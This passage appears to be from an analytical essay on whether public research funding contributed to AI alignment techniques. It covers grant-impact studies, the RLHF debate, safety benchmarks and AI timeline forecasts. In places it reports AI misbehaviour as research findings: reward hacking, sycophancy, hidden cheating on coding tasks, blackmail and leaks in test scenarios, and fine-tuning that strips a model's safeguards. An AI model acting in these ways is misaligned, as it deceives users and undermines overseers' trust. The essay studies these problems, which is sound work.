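A better design starts with all the grants, including those that led nowhere, and follows them forwards. Li et al. (2017) did this for 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2007. They looked for patents that acknowledged a grant directly, usually because the funded researchers had filed them, and for private companies' patents that cited an article a grant had paid for.

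| Link | Any patent | Patent on a marketed drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patent acknowledges the grant | 8.4% of grants | Under 1% |
| Private patent cites research from the grant | 31% | 5% |

Most of the influence was therefore indirect, as in the alignment histories, where the people who built a technique had rarely held the grant that funded the older result.

The researchers also compared basic and applied grants, using several definitions of basic research because there is no agreed one. About 35% of grants aimed at a disease produced research that a private patent cited, compared with 30% of other grants. Whether a project studied patients made almost no difference. These results count against both the view that basic research is a waste of money and the view that it is far more productive than applied research.

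A patent citation is a weak sign of influence, because applicants cite articles partly to meet legal requirements. Counting these citations also misses the training that grants pay for and the articles that influenced a patent only through other articles. The method would be even less suitable for alignment, where researchers mostly publish papers and code instead of patents. Nobody appears to have adapted the design to alignment, but someone could take every grant that the Air Force and NSF made in the relevant fields between, say, 1975 and 1985, and count how many led to a paper that later alignment papers cite for a method they use.

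In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones allowed longer chains. They connected 4.8 million American patents with 32 million research articles through citations and counted the steps in the shortest chain. Among articles that had been cited at least once, 80% led forwards to a patent, and 61% of patents led back to an article. The chains were typically two to four steps long.

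These figures are evidence that science and invention are closely connected, but they show little about what any one article contributed. If every article cites 30 others, one step backwards reaches 30 articles, two steps reach up to 900, and four steps reach up to 810,000. An alignment paper is therefore almost certain to have some NSF-funded article among its distant ancestors, whether or not NSF's money made any difference to it.

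Project Retrosight, led by Steven Wooding at RAND Europe, studied only 29 grants, but in detail. Funders in Australia, Canada and Britain had made the grants between 1989 and 1993 for research on heart disease and stroke. The researchers looked at each project's effects on medical practice and the economy as well as its publications. A minority of the projects accounted for most of the economic benefit. Basic research did well academically, but clinical research had more effect outside universities, and a project's academic output did not predict its wider effects.

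Fifteen or twenty years is a short time for basic research, so Retrosight may underrate it for the same reason Hindsight did. Twenty-nine grants are also too few to estimate how often very rare successes occur. If one grant in 500 produces something like temporal-difference learning, a sample of 29 has about a 6% chance of including at least one.

### What would have happened without the money

None of these studies measured counterfactual impact, the difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it. A technique can be built on research that a grant funded even if the grant made no difference, because another funder would have paid for the research or someone else would have made the same discovery.

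Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) estimated the effect of NIH grants by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off for funding. The two groups were nearly equal in quality, so any later difference between them was probably due to the money. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that many of the rejected researchers found money elsewhere.

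The effect looks larger for whole areas of research. In a 2019 paper, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used quirks in NIH's rules that give some areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They estimated that an extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 additional patents by private companies. This is compatible with the smaller effect in the study of NIH grants, because a rejected applicant may find another funder, while an area with more money still gets more research done.

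To measure how federal research funding affects productivity across the American economy, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens searched the history of postwar research budgets for large changes in five federal agencies' appropriations that were not responses to the state of the economy. When funding for non-defence research increased, business productivity rose, but only after about eight years or more. Their 2023 paper put the return at 150% to 300%, and a later version at 140% to 210%. They found no comparable gain from defence research.

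That last result is awkward for the alignment histories, in which the Air Force, the Navy and DARPA are among the most frequent funders. It is not decisive, because most defence research money goes to developing weapons, and grants like the one in Massachusetts are a tiny part of it. The study also measures productivity, which could rise just as much if AI systems became more useful but no safer.

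| Study | Starts from | Includes work that led nowhere | Estimates what the money changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | No | No |
| TRACES | 5 innovations | No | No |
| Li et al. | 365,380 grants | Yes | No |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | All articles and patents | Yes | No |
| Project Retrosight | 29 grants | Yes | No |
| Jacob and Lefgren | Applicants near the cut-off | Yes | Yes, for publications |
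| Azoulay and colleagues | Differences between research areas | Yes | Yes, for patents |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Changes in federal budgets | Yes | Yes, for productivity |

No such estimate exists for alignment, so the best available evidence is what else was going on when each result appeared.

The same ideas were often discovered more than once. Zermelo and Ford each found the Bradley–Terry formula independently. In their textbook, Barto and Sutton credit Ian Witten with what seems to be the earliest published temporal-difference rule, which appeared in 1977, the year their Air Force project began. Two groups developed model checking independently, a year apart.

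But rediscovery weakens the case for a particular grant more than the case for public funding in general. NSF supported one of the groups that developed model checking, and the French state probably supported the other. If only one government had funded this work, model checking would still have been developed, but if neither had, it might not have appeared for some time. A second version weakens the general case only if it was privately funded, like Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM.

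The effect of losing a grant also depends on when its result can be used. If a result can't be used until something else arrives 20 years later, losing the original grant delays the technique only if rediscovery would have taken more than 20 years. Suitable neural networks arrived about 60 years after the Bradley–Terry formula, so RLHF would almost certainly have arrived at the same time if the Department of Agriculture had never signed its contract. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation two years after Schulman published it, so a three-year delay at Berkeley could have affected their robot experiments, although they used another algorithm for Atari and might have managed with that.

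The longest lags between a grant and a technique, which make the best stories, are usually the weakest evidence that the grant changed when the technique arrived.

Defenders of foundational research can reasonably answer that a field consists of more than its formulas. By 2017 reinforcement learning had textbooks, standard test problems, and several generations of students, which had taken decades to build up. Rederiving the TD rule in 2010 would not have supplied them. The Massachusetts project therefore probably has the best claim of any in the six histories to have changed the course of events, since few others were doing such work. This is still a judgement about one case, and Witten's paper makes it less certain.

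Private money might also have paid for this research if public money had not. IBM paid for Samuel's checkers program and for TD-Gammon, and Microsoft built Z3. Since Richard Nelson's 1959 article on the economics of basic research, economists' standard reply has been that a company will spend too little on ideas that its competitors can use for free. The histories fit this fairly well. Companies paid when they could see a use, as with solvers that find bugs in software, and hardly any company would have paid two novices to assess a theory of neurons. The reply is weaker for recent work, since AI companies now fund and publish a great deal of alignment research.

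### Researchers as witnesses

Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the conclusion. Communications of the ACM planned its special issue on federal funding to mark anniversaries of NSF and its computing directorate. Its editors describe the issue as a collection of personal narratives and ask readers to share them with their elected officials. The contributors include Turing Award winners, and researchers whose grants led nowhere were unlikely to be invited. The issue therefore has the same selection problem as Hindsight, and its editors also had a motive to promote federal funding.

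A motive doesn't make a claim false, and some of the claims can be checked. The Massachusetts project's final report confirms Barto's account of who paid, but Anderson's dissertation does not confirm NSF's claim to have supported the pole-balancing experiment. First-hand accounts are therefore useful evidence of who paid, who met whom and what the conditions were. They are much less useful as evidence of what would have happened without the grant, because the recipients could not observe that.

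### Whether the pattern will repeat

Even if every historical claim is true, the six histories would not show that the same kind of funding will meet future needs. They begin with techniques that exist. An unsolved safety problem has no solution to trace back to earlier research, so the histories can't show how often older research turns out to contain what is needed.

One way to find out would be to start from the problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed five: avoiding harmful side effects, avoiding reward hacking, supervising a system when human judgement is expensive, exploring safely, and coping with situations that differ from training. Progress over the ten years since has been uneven. Learning from comparisons lets the same amount of human supervision achieve much more, and it builds on old statistical research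 that was probably publicly funded. The theory of reward hacking is much better, and includes a 1999 proof about which extra rewards are harmless, but developers still see reward hacking in their most capable models. Control engineers had methods for safe exploration long before 2016, but these need a model of the system's surroundings, which a language model's developers don't have.

This is a rough scoring of five problems by eye, and someone else might score them differently. But it at least includes the needs that older research has not met.

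## Whether the payoff went to safety or to capability

Even where public money clearly led to a technique, the technique may have advanced capability more than safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best test case. Paul Christiano developed it to help make AI safer, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Researchers still disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm.

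### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had never regarded RLHF as a complete solution, because people often can't judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well in training and then do serious harm before anyone could correct it. He wanted a working version of the basic method so that researchers could study how it fails. More ambitious proposals such as debate also require learning from expensive human judgements, which most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought impractical.

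To the charge that he had sped up AI, he gave several replies:

- RLHF added little commercial value at the time, because fine-tuning on good examples works nearly as well.
- As RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody else would develop it.
- Safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up AI, so they probably cause only a small part of its progress.
- If researchers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly.

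In a footnote, he guessed that he was among the 100 people who did the most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

### How much difference RLHF made

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that the bigger reasons for ChatGPT's success were that OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy for many people to try, at a time when few realised how good language models had become.

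Christiano estimated that the whole ChatGPT release sped up progress towards AI that matches people generally by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Both were guessing from rough totals of AI investment.

They disagreed mostly about whether fine-tuning on good conversations would have produced an equally successful product, and two comparisons failed to settle the question. OpenAI had released one model fine-tuned on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users in early 2023. One commenter guessed that it had not had RLHF, and another answered that Microsoft had probably trained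 it badly even by the standards of ordinary fine-tuning.

Habryka thought RLHF was valuable partly because it stopped chatbots from saying offensive things, a problem that had ruined earlier chatbots. If he was right, some of RLHF's commercial value came from partly solving an alignment problem, which is awkward for both sides of the debate.

Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF is plausible, but the record doesn't show when they would have done so. Several university groups had trained agents on human judgements by 2012, and he thought that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have reached RLHF or something as good without him. Habryka objected that Schulman cared about safety, and that no other laboratory focused on capability had set up RLHF before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI.

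Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is right, but if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did less good as well as less harm, and its remaining value is in having RLHF early.

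He conceded that methods meant to build on RLHF, such as debate, mostly didn't work with models of GPT-3's size and needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. He also conceded that safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

### Nielsen's objection to alignment as a goal

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, raises a broader objection that would apply even if alignment worked. He argues that the main danger of superhuman AI is the power it would give to whoever uses it. Knowledge that leads to new medicines also leads to new weapons, and other people can remove a model's safeguards or train a model without any. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an openly available model far more helpful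 for producing pandemic agents.

In Nielsen's account, RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed, and that success helped start a race towards superhuman AI. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for systems that behave acceptably to customers. They have much less reason to pay for laws, institutions and defences against dangerous technology. He would ask whether any given project makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society.

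His distinction between the two kinds of safety is useful whether or not he is right about RLHF. But most of the dangerous knowledge in a model comes from pretraining, so the main way RLHF adds to the danger he describes is by attracting money and users. Christiano and Habryka could only guess how much it added.

### When a safety score measures ability

A less speculative approach is to check whether safety tests measure anything besides ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models, starting with their scores on 12 ability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on the same scale, it used the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models as each model's capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the ability test results. The paper then ranked the models by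 capability and by each safety test and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Another model rates its answers highly | 0.79 |
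| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers | 0.62 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists trick prompts that people wrote | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability. They count a correlation below 0.40 as low, and the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

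The way a test is scored can make a gain in capability look like a gain in safety. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The first model gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and the second gets 0.09. The second looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while that of a measure of calibration alone was 0.20.

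Ren and colleagues conclude that preference alignment, as the usual tests measure it, is hard to distinguish from capability. This matters for RLHF, which trains models to give answers people prefer. The criticism of the tests is fair, but it doesn't show that RLHF adds nothing to safety. If RLHF made every model less abusive, and larger models were less abusive anyway, scores would still rise with capability. Measuring RLHF's effect requires comparing the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can do this, but argue that once a test becomes popular, developers are tempted to raise their scores by building a more capable model.

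Later studies tested models' behavior and found that safety is weakly or inconsistently related to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful options in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models overall but also among the most prone to harmful choices.

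*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures capability with two knowledge tests. One is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers also use in safety experiments on supervising AI systems. In a group of about 20 models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success at retail customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. In an expanded group of about 40, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. The uncertainty is large enough that both changes could be noise.

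Wang and colleagues also found that an apparent trade-off between two safety tests disappeared in a larger sample. The correlation between scores was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. On one of those tests, a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on the headline score. More usefully, they found that models of similar ability differed considerably in safety depending on which company built them. This suggests that developers' choices matter, though the study can't show which ones.

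### Differential progress

Almost any useful result in AI will speed up both safety and capability to some extent, so the important question is which one it speeds up more. Differential technological development is the idea that society should develop protective technologies faster and dangerous ones more slowly. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, suggests that governments and charities consider this idea when funding research, much as governments have promoted low-emission technology over more polluting alternatives.

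Suppose dangerous AI is 10 years away, a technical method for controlling it is 11 years away, and adequate laws are 12 years away. A research result that brings the control method forward by two years and dangerous AI by one makes them arrive at the same time. If it brings both forward by one year, the control method still arrives a year after dangerous AI, but the laws now arrive three years after it instead of two. A large part of Nielsen's worry is that a result can be neutral for alignment research and still leave society less prepared.

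Of the six histories, the results used mainly to train systems have the weakest claim to have favoured safety. Reinforcement learning gave AI systems new abilities, from backgammon to mathematical reasoning, but it also brought reward hacking, so on balance it has probably done more for capability so far. Whether preference learning did more for safety or capability depends on the dispute over RLHF. Inverse reinforcement learning is harder to judge because few deployed systems use it. Its theory of when a machine should accept correction is specifically about safety, but the Minecraft assistant built on it mainly improved helpfulness.

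Results used mainly to check systems have a better claim to have benefited safety, though some of them can also be used for training. Formal verification made ordinary software more secure without making AI more capable. But Lean's proof checker is hard to cheat, which makes it valuable for safety and also made it a good source of reward for training AlphaProof.

Adversarial training shows the clearest separation between safety and capability. It made Mądry's image classifier more robust but less accurate. Among 63 image classifiers trained this way, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between accuracy and resistance to the kind of attack used in training. But the correlation between accuracy and classifiers' performance on a fixed set of difficult photographs was 0.98. The separation is less clear for language models, because a company that can block dangerous requests may feel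 able to release a more capable model.

Activation patching, the main alignment technique built on causal inference, lets researchers test why a model misbehaves. It has probably added little to capability, but the evidence is thin. Ren and colleagues left out research on understanding networks' internals because it had no well-established tests, and their study doesn't cover formal verification or inverse reinforcement learning either. The judgement on causal inference and these two methods therefore rests on what people have used them for.

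### Usefulness and adoption

The "alignment tax" is the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this tax may often be below zero, so that the safer system is also more useful and developers will adopt it without being forced to. It reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. These researchers have a stake in the question, but the histories of specific techniques offer some support for the argument. RLHF spread because customers liked the results, and direct preference optimisation spread because it was cheaper. Networks trained to be easy to verify, which usually lose accuracy, have been used much less.

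Customers reward only the kinds of safety they notice. They notice insults and needless refusals, but are less likely to object to flattery or to hidden cheating on a programming task. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more sycophantic, and that this was also true of models without chat training, so RLHF can't be the whole cause. But developers have little reason to fix sycophancy when customers reward pleasant answers.

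The case against useful safety methods is that they bring in money, which pays for more powerful systems and leaves everyone less time to prepare. Christiano accepts that this happens but thinks it a poor reason to leave AI bad at doing what people want. He compares that approach to opposing a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He also expects most effective safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so extra years with weaker systems would be less useful than they seem. That argument is reasonable for technical research but weaker for legislation, because lawmakers could use the extra years whatever the systems can do.

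A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* warns that most of the ways a piece of research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach whatever conclusion they like, usually that their own work helps. Once a technique exists, developers can at least apply it to one model and measure safety and ability before and after. Funders of basic research can't run that test because there is no technique yet, as when the Department of Agriculture paid for statistical work on taste tests.

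## Long lags and short forecasts, what a funder can infer

A safety technique helps only if it is ready before people need it. In the six histories the median lag was 55 years, or about 18 counting from the latest defensible starting points. For a grant made in 2027, lags of those lengths would end in 2082 and 2045. Many forecasters expect AI systems that can do most intellectual work before then, and some expect them within a year or two.

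### Forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system that an AI company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep using. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median (the date by which he gives a 50% chance) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that they revised their estimates of how quickly METR's time horizons double, from every 5.5 months to every 4 months for Kokotajlo and every 4.5 months for Lifland.

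Their forecasts moved again in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They thought most of the acceleration came from AI itself, not from faster growth in computing power.

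Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, in the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

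Larger panels expect later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date of 2050 is conditional on that agreement, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% × 50%).

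The wording of a forecasting question can affect the answer as much as the choice of respondents. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated only by 2098.

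| Forecasters | Asked in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Experts on the Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
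| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task done better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | All occupations automatable | 50% by 2098 |

Recent evidence favours the forecasts with earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Similarly, the median expert on the Institute's panel expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

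Benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes there are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. METR also warns, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

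In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, and 2027 is soon enough to matter to anyone who funds research.

### What a lag costs

A simple model combines the lags with the forecasts:

value of a grant = usefulness of its result × P(T > L)

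L is the number of years until the result is ready, T is the number of years until people need it, and P(T > L) is the chance that the result is ready before they need it.

Suppose a funder makes two grants in January 2027, one with a five-year lag and one with a 30-year lag. Published forecasts give only a few points on the curve, so the figures between those points are illustrative.

- **Early forecast.** In August the AI Futures Project published Brendan Halstead's estimate of a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The chance that it has not arrived therefore halves from 40% to 20% in five years. If it keeps halving at that rate, it is 30% in January 2032 and 1% in January 2057.
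- **Late forecast.** The Institute's experts give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates leaves a 92% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2032, and a 51% chance that it has not arrived by 2057.

| Chance that the result is ready in time | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
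| 5-year lag | 30% | 92% |
| 30-year lag | 1% | 51% |

The slow grant is the better choice if its result would be about twice as useful under the late forecast, or about 30 times as useful under the early one. Halstead has since moved to earlier dates, which would lower both figures in the early column.

The two forecasts concern different milestones, and the model assumes that safety techniques become necessary when each is reached. But some techniques are already needed, and others might still help after the milestone. The model also assumes that the lag is known in advance, but a funder can only guess it. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of succeeding in five years and otherwise takes 30. Under the early forecast, its chance of being ready in time is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 4%, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the possibility of success in five years. A funder who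 believes the early forecast should therefore judge basic research mainly by its chance of an early result.

The historical lags are also a poor guide to L. They include years when a finished result was waiting for other developments, such as neural networks in the case of the Bradley–Terry formula. L measures only the time until a result could be used if people wanted it, which was about two years for that formula. A funder who sets L to 55 years will be far too pessimistic about basic research whose other ingredients already exist. The long lag is more realistic for research that needs further discoveries before anyone can use it.

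### Paying only for near-term work

If the early forecast is right, a funder should put everything into work that will be ready within a few years, such as testing and monitoring released models and improving their safeguards. Some people who hold this forecast would put politics ahead of research. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

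This policy lacks a fallback. Mowshowitz says a plan that assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027, and fails if they take longer, is as bad as one that assumes more time.

Postponing foundational research is easier to justify for a single project than for a field. A funder could spend everything on urgent work first, then start the 30-year project in 2032 if AGI has not arrived. Under the late forecast, this delay lowers the project's chance of being ready in time from 51% to 44%, a modest reduction. But a field such as reinforcement learning depends on trained people, and if a funder stops paying for five years, some of them leave and do not come back.

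### Foundations as insurance

A funder who doesn't know which forecast is right can average them. At even odds, the five-year grant has a 61% chance of being ready in time and the 30-year grant 26%, so the slow grant needs to be only 2.4 times as useful to be worth as much. Even for a funder who is 90% sure of the early forecast, it would need to be about six times as useful, not 30. Nearly all the value of slow research comes from the possibility that AI takes longer, so even a small chance of that is enough to justify some of it.

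People who expected slower progress have recently been wrong more often, so giving their dates equal weight in the average may mean combining a good forecast with a bad one. If the late forecast should get a probability of 2% instead of 50%, the required ratio rises to about 16.

However, the early forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Since August, the AI Futures Project has said that its dates are for progress as fast as is technically feasible. Several of the people who hold those forecasts are campaigning for a pause, and if they succeed, there will be more time before people need the new techniques. Slow research is worth most in that case. This is a stronger reason to keep funding foundational research than doubts about the forecasters' skill, but it depends on whether governments and companies act, and the forecasts don't include the likelihood of that.

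A funder cannot infer from any of this how much to spend. That depends on how much more useful a slow result would be than a quick one, and nobody has measured this for alignment research.

### Paying for the last step

The last step has often been short, as when Vig and colleagues applied Pearl's definitions to a language model in a single study. A funder who pays for this kind of work gets a result soon and pays nothing extra for the decades of earlier research behind it. In the model, such work is as useful as the old foundations and produces results within five years.

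Such work is also the most likely to happen without public money. Companies have strong reasons to turn existing results into products, and AI progress can overtake a project before it starts, which was partly why ARIA cancelled its £18 million competition. If somebody else would have taken the last step within a year, the grant brought it forward by a year at most.

This objection applies most to methods that make a chatbot more pleasant to use, since customers pay for those, and less to checking methods, which customers rarely notice. A public funder could therefore concentrate on finding hidden cheating, verifying code and testing explanations of what a network is doing.

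If no existing result solves a problem, such as how to specify what an assistant must never do, there is no last step to pay for and the policy can't help. A funder can find out whether such a result exists only by searching older fields, which would be fairly cheap if done by people who know both those fields and alignment.

### Counting on AI to shorten the lags

AI might compress decades of basic research into a few years. Some evidence now exists on how much AI contributes to research, mostly from AI companies studying their own field.

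METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff using its most capable unreleased model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

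Halstead mentions preliminary results on "research taste", roughly the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts on tasks whose answers could be verified. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment. So AI already helps a great deal with parts of research, but no one has shown that it can develop a new theory from first idea to working technique.

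Even if AI could speed up the research that alignment techniques build on, it would also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Suppose the groundwork for a technique takes 30 years at the ordinary pace of research, and dangerous AI is 10 years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, the groundwork takes 15 years and dangerous AI arrives in five. For the groundwork to be ready first, AI would have to speed it up more than three times as much as capability research.

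That is conceivable for some fields. Mathematical work needs little computing power, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a result immediately, so an AI system can try many approaches and discard the failures. Capability research, by contrast, often has to wait for expensive training runs. AI has helped most with tasks whose results can be checked quickly, and much of alignment lacks such checks. For example, nobody can quickly check whether a theory of human values is right.

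The models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were internal and unreleased, so researchers on public grants would get comparable tools later than the people building more capable systems. If AI is going to shorten the lags, a public funder probably gains more by paying for computing power and early access to strong models than by making conventional grants larger. It could even make sense to save some of the money until the tools improve, though under the early forecast there may be little time left to spend it.

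### What public money does now

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, may be the largest public fund devoted specifically to alignment research in universities and non-profits. It has over £27 million, less than half the £59 million of Safeguarded AI, and makes grants of up to £1 million, with some larger ones. At £1 million each, it would pay for 27 projects.

The money and support come from an unusual mixture of backers:

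- British public bodies, including the Institute, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA
- the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes
- companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services
- charitable and private funders, including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy

Company money makes the fund bigger, but some of the backers sell the systems that the research is supposed to check.

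The Institute wants contributions from fields including cognitive science, learning theory and information theory. Its advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to invent interactive proofs, and Zico Kolter, who worked on randomised smoothing. Older results by both already have some connection with AI safety. The project is probably closest to funding the last step, because it invites specialists from established fields to apply what they know, though some of the theory it supports could take much longer to be useful.

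In the United States, NSF's most direct effort has been Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme set up in 2023 with Open Philanthropy. It funded research on how to design learning systems that come with evidence of their safety. NSF also supports relevant work through its AI institutes, one of which helped fund recent research on debate, and through ordinary grants in computer science, mathematics and psychology.

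Those ordinary grants have been under pressure. In early 2025 NSF dismissed about 170 employees and later reinstated roughly half of them. That spring it cancelled more than 1,500 existing grants. In May the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress instead approved $8.75 billion in January 2026, about 3% less than the year before. Most of NSF's budget has nothing to do with AI safety, but the cut of around $300 million was still roughly eight times the size of the Alignment Project.

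Some of the damage came before Congress voted, when NSF offered 1,000 graduate research fellowships in April 2025, about half the usual number. It added 500 in June. Dylan Hadfield-Menell held an NSF graduate research fellowship when he worked on the assistance game. A fellowship can have a much shorter lag than the research it pays for, because a student can switch to a more urgent problem while still in training.
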